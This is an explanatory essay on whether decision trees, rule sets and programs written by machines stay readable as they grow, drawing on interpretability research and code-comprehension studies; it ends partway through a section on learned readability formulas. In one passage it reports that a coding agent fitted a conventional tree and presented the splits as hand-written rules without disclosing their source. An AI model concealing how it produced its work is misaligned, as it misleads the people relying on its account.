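# Whether machine-written programs and rule sets stay readable at useful sizes

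## What programs and rule sets do machines write for people to read?

A machine-learning model is a procedure for turning an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as a prediction that the applicant will repay. In a neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots and image recognition, the procedure is arithmetic on a very large number of learned weights. A person who reads those weights learns almost nothing about what the network will do, so people call such a model a black box. Other models look more like ordinary writing. They may be charts of yes-or-no tests, lists of if-then rules, or computer programs like those a software engineer might write.

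Learning algorithms have produced decision trees and rules for decades, and language models, the neural networks that generate text, now write rules and whole programs too. A generated artifact is a decision tree, rule set or program that an algorithm or a language model wrote and that runs without that model. The usual argument for generated artifacts is that they allow inspection, meaning that a person can read them to learn what they do and find faults. This is easy to accept for ten rules or a screen of code, but much less clear for hundreds of rules or tens of thousands of lines.

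### One classifier in three forms

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Most readable classifiers work on tabular data, which is data in rows and named columns. A common exercise is to predict from such data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) gives a rule that a language model wrote for this task. The rule predicts a high income for married people aged 30 or over who have at least a bachelor's degree and work at least 40 hours a week. The toy classifier below leaves out marriage and adds a second set of conditions that predict a high income for people without a degree. Its thresholds are only illustrative.

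As a decision tree, it looks like this:

```
Degree?
  yes: 40 or more hours a week?
         yes: aged 30 or over?
                yes: HIGH
                no:  LOW
         no:  LOW
  no:  50 or more hours a week?
         yes: aged 40 or over?
                yes: HIGH
                no:  LOW
         no:  LOW
```

Each test is at an internal node of the tree and each answer is at a leaf. A reader classifies someone by starting at the top and following the branch that fits until they reach a leaf. A 35-year-old graduate who works 45 hours a week passes three tests and is classified as HIGH.

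The same classifier can be a rule list, an ordered set of rules in which the first match decides:

```
IF       fewer than 40 hours a week             THEN low
ELSE IF  degree AND aged 30 or over             THEN high
ELSE IF  50 or more hours AND aged 40 or over   THEN high
ELSE     low
```

Rivest (1987) introduced this form in *Learning Decision Lists*, defining it as a sequence of pairs (*f*₁, *v*₁), …, (*f*ᵣ, *v*ᵣ), each made of a condition and an answer. The output for an input *x* is the answer *v*ⱼ from the first pair whose condition *f*ⱼ(*x*) is true. The last condition is always true, so every input gets an answer. Because the order of the rules matters, the second rule in the example applies only to people who work 40 hours or more, even though it doesn't mention working hours. The first rule has already dealt with everyone else.

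In a decision set the rules have no order, and each one states its conditions in full:

```
IF  degree AND 40 or more hours AND aged 30 or over   THEN high
IF  50 or more hours AND aged 40 or over              THEN high
Default: low
```

*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) gives the formal definition. If an input satisfies exactly one rule, that rule supplies the answer. If it satisfies none, a default label applies, and if it satisfies several, a tie-breaking function chooses between them. A 45-year-old graduate who works 55 hours a week satisfies both rules above, but both give the same answer. The default and the tie-breaking function are still part of the model, and in the paper's experiments one or the other decided between 14% and 22% of cases.

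The three versions agree on every possible person. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that trees, lists and sets can all express the same decisions. Anyone can turn a tree into a decision set by writing one rule per leaf, because every path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a chain of conditions. The forms differ once rule length is limited. Rivest proved that rule lists with at most *k* conditions per rule can express everything that trees of depth *k* can, and some other functions too. The choice of form therefore affects how much a person has to read. The toy tree needs five tests and six leaves to express what the decision set does in two rules and a default.

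### Votes, ensembles and ordinary programs

Rules can also vote. In the classifiers that Kumar and colleagues build, each rule carries a weight, and the prediction is high if the following sum is positive:

$$F(x) = b + \sum_t \alpha_t\, r_t(x)$$

Here *r*ₜ(*x*) is 1 if rule *t* applies to the person and 0 if it does not, αₜ is the weight of the rule, and *b* is a starting score that stands for the default. The weight depends on how cleanly the rule separates the training examples:

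$$\alpha_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p_t+\epsilon}{q_t+\epsilon}$$

The training examples carry weights that add up to 1. Here *p*ₜ is the total weight of the high earners the rule covers, *q*ₜ is the total weight of the other people it covers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The marriage-and-degree rule covered high earners with 14.1% of the total weight and other people with 1.6%, which gives it a vote of about 1.04. A rule adds nothing to the score of a person it does not cover.

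A scoring system is a still simpler kind of vote, with small whole numbers as weights. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. Four of its five items add a point each, and the fifth, being 40 or older at release, subtracts one. The total runs from −1 (a risk of 11.9%) to 4 (95.3%).

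A tree ensemble averages or adds the outputs of many decision trees. A random forest averages trees grown on different random samples of the data. Boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting errors that the earlier ones left, and adds their outputs. The answer depends on all the trees together, so a reader who understands one of several hundred knows little about their combined output.

Ordinary programs have no fixed template. They can contain loops, functions that call other functions, and values that change as the program runs. Programs and rules can also be combined. For example, a decision tree may test the output of a long Python function, whereas the toy tree tests a person's age.

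### Two ways of producing them

Older methods use search. Tree-growing algorithms such as ID3 and CART, both from the 1980s, start with a single leaf that holds all the training examples. They try the available tests and thresholds on it and keep the split that makes the two resulting groups as uniform as possible, ideally with all the high earners on one side. They then repeat this step on the new leaves. These algorithms are greedy, meaning they never go back to check whether a different first test would have led to a smaller tree. Rudin complains that such methods may produce 200 logical conditions where 5 would be as accurate.

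The remedy is to make size part of what the search minimises:

$$\min_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies example } i] \;+\; \lambda\cdot \text{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of the *n* training examples that the model *f* gets wrong. The second adds a penalty of λ for every rule or leaf. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. A model deliberately kept small in this way is called sparse. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in general, but an algorithm called CORELS finds it for rule lists by proving that it can skip most of the candidates. On a dataset of defendants from Broward County, Florida, it found the optimal list in under a minute.

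A language model can write code in rounds. It writes a piece of code, a separate program scores it on data, and the model receives the score before writing the next piece. Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, trace this method to FunSearch, in which a language model proposes versions of a function and receives earlier versions with their scores in later rounds. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, uses larger models and does more to keep the candidates varied.

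Poesia and Sampaio use the idea to give decision trees better features to test. In chess, a tree given only the raw board must test one square at a time, and a single square reveals almost nothing about who is winning. A function that adds up the value of each side's remaining pieces takes a few lines of Python, and even a very shallow tree that tests its result predicts the winner clearly better than chance. One of their two algorithms grows the tree and writes the functions together. It finds the leaf that contributes the most error, then prompts a language model with the chain of tests leading there and some of the leaf's examples, requesting new functions that might tell those examples apart. It adds the best split to the tree and repeats. In one chess model, this loop continued until the functions came to as many as 50,000 lines.

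A similar but much smaller loop produced the income rule that Kumar and colleagues print. The language model saw 100 examples and could test any draft on the full training set. It began with marriage and a degree, added the 40-hour condition, tried an unrelated idea about capital gains, then returned to the earlier draft and added the age limit. This lowered the weight of wrongly covered people from 2.1% to 1.6% without dropping any high earners.

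Machines write whole programs in the same way, but with tests in place of training data. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) examines how coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands, write complete chess engines. In one run the agent made 331 writes and edits over 37 steps, and much of that work was repairing an existing file after the engine miscounted legal moves or its match results dropped. For an engine in Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language, the agent wrote Python code that generated the Brainfuck, so anyone who wanted to understand that engine would do better to read the Python.

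Tests and matches check a program only on the cases somebody ran. A specification states precisely what a program must do, but not how it must do it. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification for every permitted input.

A reader cannot always tell which method produced a program or rule set. When Kumar and colleagues asked general-purpose coding agents to write readable classifiers, an agent called Sol installed a standard machine-learning library in 10 of its 24 runs. In one of these runs, it fitted a conventional decision tree and copied the splits out as if-then rules, and nothing in the finished text showed that the rules came from a fitted tree.

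However it was produced, the finished program or rule set runs on its own. A classifier from Kumar and colleagues, for example, is a few Python functions and a sum, and it makes predictions without calling a language model. Inspection depends on this independence, because if the code passed difficult cases back to the model that wrote it, a reader could not tell from the code how that black box would decide them.

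### The case for reading

The best-known argument for readable models is Rudin's, which concerns high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Rudin objects to training a black box and then building a second, simpler model to explain it. A completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the black box and could replace it, so an explanation that exists alongside a black box must misrepresent it somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person who receives it cannot tell that it is wrong.

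Even when an explanation's outputs closely match a model's, the two may rely on different facts. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and concluded that it mattered in COMPAS. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data.

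Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses 130 or more factors, with a rule list that CORELS found for Broward County. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On that county's data, the two have similar rates of true and false positives. A judge can see at once that the rule list ignores how serious the current charge is, and can allow for that. COMPAS ignores it as well, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Clerical errors are also less of a problem with the rule list because there is less to enter. If typists get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain a mistake.

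Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally good readable model exists. How often one exists is an empirical question. Rudin reports never having met a high-stakes problem that required a black box, which is one researcher's experience, though it spans healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit. An imperfect explanation can still be useful. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that a diagnostic model can help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, even if this reveals nothing about how the model works. Reading a model, by contrast, lets people check the model itself, though Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that they may well end up distrusting it.

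### The same notation at any size

The Broward County list has three rules. A decision tree with 5 nodes has two tests and three leaves. One with about 5,000 nodes has about 2,500 tests and as many leaves. Printed one node to a line, it would fill a hundred pages. Each line uses the same notation as the small tree and is as plain. But to find out which people the tree classes as high earners, a reader must collect leaves scattered across those hundred pages, and each leaf depends on every test on the path to it.

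Quinlan (1986), in *Simplifying Decision Trees*, already warned that trees grown from examples were often too complex for experts to understand, and questioned whether such "opaque structures" counted as knowledge, however well they worked. The paper compared four methods of shrinking a tree without making it less accurate. Lipton went further, arguing that neither trees nor rule systems are inherently readable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

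Rudin would not defend the 5,000-node tree, because the case for readable models rests on constraining them until people can use them. But people can easily label a method "interpretable" regardless of the size of the models it produces. For example, with the same configuration and 2,000 training examples, the rule learner of Kumar and colleagues produced classifiers with between 1 and 74 rules.

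## Must a reader follow the whole model, or only each part?

Whether a classifier with 74 rules counts as readable depends on what the reader needs to know. One reader may want to know why it rejected a particular applicant, while another may want assurance that it never rejects anyone for being unmarried. Lipton complained that papers call models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished three things people mean when they call a model transparent.

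Simulatability concerns the entire model and, in the strictest sense, means that a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton's working version requires that a person can use the input and the model's parameters to step through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability concerns the parts, and requires that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A tree node that picks out patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150 meets this standard, but a test on an anonymous column called x17 does not, no matter how short the tree is. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution. Lipton noted in 2016 that nobody could give such a guarantee for deep neural networks.

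Algorithmic transparency helps a reader least. CORELS comes with a proof that its rule list is optimal, but a reader can't learn from the proof what the list does. Some later papers use "algorithmic transparency" differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose mathematical process from input to output can be examined. A printed program of any length meets that definition, so the definition doesn't distinguish short rule lists from long ones.

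The other two standards, simulatability and decomposability, are harder to rank. Under Lipton's definitions, a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. For example, a reader can work through two rules about columns x17 and x3 in seconds without knowing what the columns represent. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nevertheless treats all three standards as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable.

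### Twenty tests and a million leaves

In a balanced binary tree, every path from the top to a leaf has the same length. If that length is *d*, each decision takes *d* tests and the tree has 2ᵈ leaves. Another level adds one test to each decision and doubles the number of leaves.

| Depth | Tests for one decision | Leaves | Pages, at 50 nodes a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 41 |
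| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 | about 42,000 |

A reader who takes one second per test can trace any decision in the depth-20 tree in 20 seconds. Reading every test once would take 12 days without a break, and to follow the whole tree the reader would also have to remember them all.

Lipton allows for two kinds of simulatability, one based on the model's total size and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measure the two separately for programs that choose actions in games and control tasks. They rewrite each program as plain step-by-step Python, then record how long it takes to choose one action and its total size in bytes. A large tree can still be quick because each decision uses only one path.

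A small neural network can be smaller than the big tree. With ten inputs and one hidden layer of five units, a network has 61 parameters and needs 55 multiplications per prediction, which a patient person can do with a calculator. A linear model with 10,000 non-zero weights needs 10,000 multiplications. Lipton's point about compact networks rests on this sort of comparison. But doing the arithmetic doesn't teach the person what any of the 61 parameters stands for.

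Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, rank the models the other way. They prove, under standard assumptions, that some questions about a model's predictions are computationally harder to answer for neural networks than for trees or linear models. This is compatible with Lipton's position, because they compare how hard whole classes of models are for a computer to analyze as the models grow, while Lipton compares how hard one large tree and one small network are for a person to follow.

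### Why this decision, or does it ever do that?

Local inspection asks why the model made a particular decision. Global inspection asks about its behaviour on every possible input, for example whether it ever does some particular thing. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, make the difference exact. Take a model *f*, an input *x* and a set *S* of its features. The set is locally sufficient for *x* if

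$$\forall z:\quad f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$$

If this person's values for the features in *S* stay fixed, the output stays the same no matter how all the other values change. The set is globally sufficient if this holds for every *x*.

In the toy income tree from earlier, a 28-year-old graduate who works 45 hours a week passes through three tests, on degree, hours and age, and gets LOW. Age alone is locally sufficient here, because no branch gives HIGH to anyone under 30. All three features are still globally necessary, because each one changes the answer for somebody.

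The graduate could not have learned from the path that the degree made no difference, because the path lists all three tests. Only the other half of the tree shows this. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found the same problem in published trees whose designers had optimised them for sparsity. Between 55% and 75% of the paths contained features that the explanation did not need, and on one path three of the five features were unnecessary. A computer can remove these features in negligible time, but a person who just follows the path gets a correct explanation with unnecessary features included. Izza and colleagues warn that in medicine these could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

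To contest a decision, a person mostly needs to inspect only the part of the model that produced it. Lipton, writing about European proposals to make algorithmic decisions contestable, argued that a useful explanation must rest on claims that a person could show to be false, and must offer a way to change the decision if they are. An applicant whose path through a decision tree includes "fewer than 40 hours a week" can produce a payslip to dispute it. The applicant may also ask what would have to change to get a different answer. Izza and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of explanation and prove that, in a tree, each such answer corresponds to the conditions on one of its paths. The applicant may therefore need to look at some other paths, but not the whole tree.

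How much of a model a reader must follow to check for bias depends on whether the aim is to find bias or rule it out. If two applicants differ only in sex and get different answers, the model uses sex, and a reader can show this by tracing two paths. Ruling this out requires showing that no such pair exists, or equivalently that some globally sufficient set of features leaves out sex. For a tree, this can be as easy as searching the text for the word "sex". But the search will miss proxies, which are features that correlate with sex and affect the answers in its place. Finding proxies requires data on how the model treats different groups, as well as the text.

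A reader must account for the whole model to rule out a rare harmful behaviour. Suppose one leaf of the depth-20 tree recommends a fatal dose of a drug. An auditor who reads 10,000 paths chosen at random has less than a 1% chance of seeing that leaf, even if every path is clear. After a patient has died from that dose, the auditor can find the leaf by following the 20 tests on that patient's path.

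Global questions are sometimes easier for a computer than local ones. Bassan and colleagues prove that for decision trees, a computer can find the smallest globally sufficient set efficiently, but finding the smallest locally sufficient set is NP-complete. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient general method exists for the local problem. For linear models, the global problem is the harder one. The 42,000 pages are mainly an obstacle for human readers.

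### Small enough to simulate, or clear in every part

The main strength of simulatability is that claims about it can be proved wrong by experiment. An experimenter can give people the model and some inputs, ask them for the outputs, and mark their answers. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did this with multiple-choice questions about the outputs of formulas, while noting that no standard protocol exists.

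A model must be small for a reader to follow all of it. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a very large number of simple rules prevents a person from working out the decision in their head, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* keeps its decision trees simulatable by capping their depth. Finding how low the cap must be takes experiments on readers. Lipton thought that, given the limits of human cognition, disagreement over what counts as a "reasonable" time to work through a model might span only several orders of magnitude. But ten rules and ten thousand are three orders of magnitude apart, so the definition of simulatability alone leaves most of the disputed cases open.

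Decomposability has no such limit. The million-leaf tree is decomposable if its columns have plain names and its thresholds make sense. Reading part by part can also expose serious faults. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but using the model to decide whom to treat first would have put them in danger. A doctor who read a rule like that could object to it without following the rest of the model.

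Decomposability doesn't account for how parts affect one another. Even the meaning of a single weight can depend on the rest of the model. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Programs have the same weakness. One function might return a patient's weight in pounds while another calculates a dose from a weight in kilograms. Each function is correct by itself, but together they more than double the dose.

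A tree ensemble can be hard to analyze even when each tree is simple. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies questions such as whether a given set of features settles a prediction. A computer can answer this efficiently for one decision tree, but for ensembles of many trees the problem is intractable in general, even if every tree is tiny. The number of possible leaf combinations suggests why. Three trees with four leaves each can produce at most 64 combinations, whereas a hundred such trees can produce up to 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. The paper finds that the problem becomes manageable again when the number of trees is small. With linear models, however, combining just two is enough to make it intractable.

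### The comparison with large software

A common reply is that engineers rely on operating systems and bank payment software even though nobody can simulate either in full. Lipton similarly remarks that people have none of the three kinds of transparency and still make most important decisions.

The reply shows that people can sensibly rely on something they cannot simulate. But much of that reliance comes from tests, monitoring and years of use. A black box can have all of these too, so they are no reason to prefer a readable program.

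The part that does depend on reading comes from how engineers divide their programs. A program of 50,000 lines might be split into 1,000 functions of 50 lines, each of which calls five others. To check one function, an engineer reads its 50 lines and a short description of each of the five it calls, then checks those five in the same way. Someone still has to read all 50,000 lines, but nobody has to keep more than a page or so in mind at once. This works only if the descriptions cover everything that matters to the caller. In the dosing example, a description that mentioned "the patient's weight" without the unit would let the error through.

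A tree grown by splitting data usually has no such divisions. A branch halfway down the depth-20 tree applies to whoever gave ten particular answers, and there may be no shorter way to describe it than to list those answers. The comparison with software is therefore a better argument for large programs with well-chosen parts than for large trees. It also does not solve the auditor's problem, because engineers regularly find serious bugs in software they have read, tested and used for years.

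### Does reading make people better at the task?

In *Machine Learning in the Next Five Years* (1988), Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, proposed judging a learned model by its effect on people. He set out three levels of learner. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better at the task than people who studied only the training data.

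Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, turned the highest level into a measurement. One group of people studies a set of examples *E*. Another group briefly studies the program *M*(*E*) that an algorithm learned from the same examples. Both groups then classify new cases, the second without looking at the program again. If *C* is a group's average accuracy and *S* the population they come from, the learner is ultra-strong when

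$$C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E)$$

The million-leaf tree counts as the output of a strong learner in Michie's sense because it consists of symbols. People who argue for generated artifacts usually infer from this that the reader benefits, but Michie's highest level requires evidence of that benefit. Studying a model can even do harm. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) reports that people given an overly demanding learned theory did worse than people who learned unaided.

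Michie had met the problem of size in chess. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, worked with a complete database for the ending of king and two bishops against king and queen, which has about a hundred million positions. The database gave the result and the best move for any position. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of its longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie attributed this to the complexity of the problem, though the grandmasters who didn't reply may have had other reasons. They wanted machines to produce concepts that would let experts master such endings. They also considered it dangerous to automate tasks like air-traffic control with rules that only computers could interpret.

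Michie's ultra-strong standard, which requires that people perform better after studying a program, suits teaching better than auditing. The test uses randomly drawn cases, so missing a leaf of a decision tree that applies to one case in a million barely lowers a reader's score. A decision tree for dosing could meet the standard by teaching doctors to choose better doses, even if none of them had noticed a rarely used leaf that prescribes a fatal dose.

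## How is the complexity of a tree, rule set or program measured?

Testing people on a model, as Michie's standard requires, is slow and expensive, so most researchers and software tools instead count features of the model's text, such as its rules, branches or lines. A computer can do this in milliseconds, and a search algorithm can keep the counts low while it builds the model. Several groups have run tests with programmers to see whether the counts match what readers find hard.

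### Rules, leaves and bits

Suppose a small lender uses this decision set:

```
IF  steady job  AND  owns home   THEN approve
IF  steady job  AND  savings     THEN approve
IF  steady job  AND  guarantor   THEN approve
IF  owns home   AND  savings     THEN approve
IF  owns home   AND  guarantor   THEN approve
IF  savings     AND  guarantor   THEN approve
Default: refuse
```

It has six rules with two conditions each, so 12 conditions in total. Another common measure is overlap, the share of cases that satisfy more than one rule:

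$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_t r_t(x_i)\ge 2\Big]$$

As before, *r*ₜ(*x*) is 1 if rule *t* applies to case *x* and 0 otherwise. Four yes-or-no conditions allow 16 kinds of applicant, and five of these match more than one rule. If all 16 are equally common, the overlap is 31%. The overlap is harmless here because every rule gives the same answer.

For a tree, the usual counts are its leaves and its depth, which is the number of tests on the longest path. The smallest tree that makes the lender's decisions has nine tests, ten leaves and a depth of four. The average path length weights each path by how often cases follow it:

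$$\bar{d} = \sum_{\ell} p_\ell\, d_\ell$$

Here *p*ₗ is the share of cases that end at leaf ℓ, and *d*ₗ is the number of tests on the way there. If all 16 kinds of applicant are equally common, the average is 3.1 tests. If nine applicants in ten had both a job and a home, and the tree tested those first, the average would be at most 2.2, though the tree would still have ten leaves.

The six rules cover every pair of the four conditions, so together they approve anyone who meets at least two. A short Python program does the same, since Python counts a yes as 1 and a no as 0:

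```
def approve(job, home, savings, guarantor):
    return job + home + savings + guarantor >= 2
```

Description length measures trees, rules and programs by the number of bits needed to write them down in a fixed language. In a language that uses four bits per rule to mark which conditions the rule includes, the lender's rules take 24 bits. In a language that can express "at least *k* of these", they take six bits, with four marking the conditions and two giving *k*. A bare table of the answers for all 16 kinds of applicant takes 16 bits. The table is shorter than the 24-bit rules, but few people would find it easier to read.

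A standard result in information theory limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two general-purpose programming languages *A* and *B*, the shortest descriptions of the same function *f* satisfy

$$|L_A(f) - L_B(f)| \le c_{AB}$$

The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages, and it doesn't depend on *f*. It may be negligible for an artifact of a million bits, but it can be far larger than the complexity of a set of six rules.

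### Four measures for code

The oldest measure of a program is its number of lines. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, measures branching instead. It treats the program as a flowchart with *N* boxes and *E* arrows between them:

$$M = E - N + 2$$

For a single function, cyclomatic complexity equals the number of decision points plus one. The lender's rules can be written as six statements of the form `if job and home: return True`, followed by `return False`. The flowchart has a box for each of the six tests, one for each of the two answers and one for the end. These nine boxes are joined by 14 arrows, so the score is 14 − 9 + 2 = 7.

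Halstead volume, from 1977, depends on vocabulary:

$$V = N \log_2 \eta$$

In this formula, *N* is the number of symbols in the program, counting repeats, and η is the number of different symbols. Symbols include operators such as `+` and `if`, and the names and values they act on. *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics* (Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto, 2023) cites an interpretation of the volume as the number of bits needed to specify the program, since choosing one of η symbols takes log₂ η bits. The volume is therefore a crude description length.

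SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 as a measure of how hard code is to understand. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) summarises it in three rules. Shorthand that condenses several statements into one adds no points. Each break in the straight-line flow, such as a loop, a condition or a run of logical operators, adds a point. A loop or condition inside another adds a further point for each level of nesting. In an example from Lavazza and colleagues, an `if` contains a `for` loop that contains a `while` loop. This scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, but the same three statements in sequence score 3. Cyclomatic complexity is 4 in both cases.

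These are the scores for the lender's two programs, leaving out the line that names the function:

| Measure | Six rules as code | Counting program |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 7 | 1 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 7 | 1 |
| Halstead volume | 38 × log₂ 9 ≈ 120 bits | 10 × log₂ 8 = 30 bits |
| Cognitive complexity | 12 | 0 |

All four favour the counting program, and most programmers would probably agree. A loan officer who has never programmed might prefer the six rules.

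Some tools combine several measures into one number. The maintainability index, in the version that Lavazza and colleagues use, is

$$MI = 171 - 5.2\ln V - 0.23\,M - 16.2\ln(\text{lines})$$

The index is largely a measure of length. Doubling the number of lines lowers it by 11 points through the last term alone, and it would take 49 more branches to lower it as much through the cyclomatic term.

### Equal scores, unequal difficulty

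If someone renames the lender's four inputs, the counting program might become `return x17 + x3 + x8 + x21 >= 2`. All four scores stay the same, because none of them depends on what a name means, but the program is no longer decomposable.

Poor names also slow down people who only need to work out what a program prints. Peitek (2022), in *A Neuro-Cognitive Perspective of Program Comprehension*, had programmers do this for short Java programs, some with meaningful names and some with scrambled ones such as "cjviij". The 19 more experienced participants took 55 seconds on average with meaningful names and 90 with scrambled ones, and were about equally accurate with both.

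Programs can also differ in difficulty when names give no help and the scores match. For a brain-imaging study, Peitek, Apel and colleagues (2021), in *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, gave 19 students 16 short programs stripped of clues to their purpose. The students had up to a minute to work out what each would print. Three of the programs have 17 lines each:

| Program | Cyclomatic complexity | Data-flow score | Correct | Average time |
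|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane check | 7 | 13 | 100% | 21.5 s |
| Sort four elements | 7 | 61 | 79% | 41.4 s |
| Average of an array | 3 | 17 | 47% | 49.0 s |

The hurricane check and the sorting program have the same line count and cyclomatic complexity, but the sorting program took students nearly twice as long. The averaging program was the hardest of the three, although it has the fewest branches. DepDegree, a data-flow measure, counts the dependencies between values that a reader must keep track of. It gives the hurricane check and the sorting program different scores, but it scores the averaging program much lower than the sorting program, even though more students got the sorting program right.

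### Testing the measures on programmers

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues ran the broadest test in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2019). They computed 121 measures for 50 Java methods (named blocks of code, like functions) from ten real systems. The measures covered the code, its documentation and the reader's experience. The 63 participants, 38 of them bachelor's students, each received up to eight methods and could look up anything they needed. When participants said they understood a method, the researchers hid it and asked three questions, such as what an abbreviation meant or what a call to another method was for.

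Scalabrino and colleagues compared the resulting 444 evaluations with the measures using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 or −1 when they match or reverse each other. The strongest correlations between a measure and any sign of understanding were about 0.16 in size. Of the 73 measures left after the researchers removed near-duplicates, 51 had no meaningful correlation with any outcome. Statistical models that combined the measures did better, with a correlation of up to 0.37 with the share of questions answered correctly, but their typical error was still about one question in three. Their predictions of reading time were off by about two minutes, when the average reading time was under two and a half.

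Readers could also misjudge their own understanding. Scalabrino and colleagues interviewed five experienced developers about the method that participants had understood least. Four of the five failed to understand it, and one of those four still called it understandable.

Muñoz Barón and colleagues got a better result for cognitive complexity. Until then the main evidence for it was that developers in 22 open-source projects mostly fixed the code it flagged, which shows that they accepted the measure but not that it tracks understanding. The researchers pooled ten earlier experiments, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations, and computed average correlations:

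| Outcome | Studies | Average correlation with cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 |
| Rated ease of understanding | 4 | −0.29 |
| Correct answers | 6 | −0.13 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 0.40 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 0.00 |

The correlation with time means that cognitive complexity accounts for about 29% of the variation in how long code takes to understand. Correlations in individual studies ranged from −0.03 to 0.94. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that the result for correct answers may be weak because people spend longer on difficult code until they get it right. This weak result is a serious gap for inspection, since an auditor cares more about missing a fault than about finishing early.

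The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Scalabrino and colleagues tried to predict how well a particular person would understand a particular method, and found that understanding depended slightly more on the person than on the code. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged over readers first, which removes most of those differences between people. They also converted rank correlations to another scale, on which 0.16 becomes about 0.25. Structural measures can therefore give some indication of which code is harder on average, but very little indication of whether a given reader has understood it.

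Lavazza and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with a more realistic task. Three master's students found and fixed faults in 32 methods from open-source projects, working without a time limit until their corrections passed the tests. Models based on one or two code measures predicted the time needed with an average error of around 30%, and cognitive complexity was not clearly better than older measures at predicting it. Three students are too few to show how well the measures work for programmers in general.

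Brain imaging can test complexity measures without relying on readers' answers or ratings. In the study by Peitek and colleagues, participants read the 16 programs in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain. A network of brain areas that is active at rest becomes less active when people concentrate, and the researchers used the size of this drop as a sign of mental effort. They tested 41 code measures and concluded that the measures explain programmers' thinking only to a limited degree. Longer text affected attention, and a larger vocabulary put more load on working memory.

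None of these experiments tested very large programs. Scalabrino and colleagues chose methods of 30 to 70 lines, and the programs shown in the scanner had to fit on one screen of 30 lines. In nine of the ten datasets that Muñoz Barón and colleagues pooled, half the pieces of code scored 4 or less for cognitive complexity. The weak correlation between length and understanding among 50-line methods may therefore not hold for programs of 5,000 lines.

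### Learning the measure from readers

Instead of guessing what makes a model hard to read, researchers can fit a measure to people's answers. The survey behind *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* drew 334 responses. Half of its questions asked about the output of a mathematical formula, and the other half asked how the formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it stays bounded. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence in them and fitted a readability score to the result, as a percentage:

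$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_{nao} - 4.5\,n_{naoc}$$

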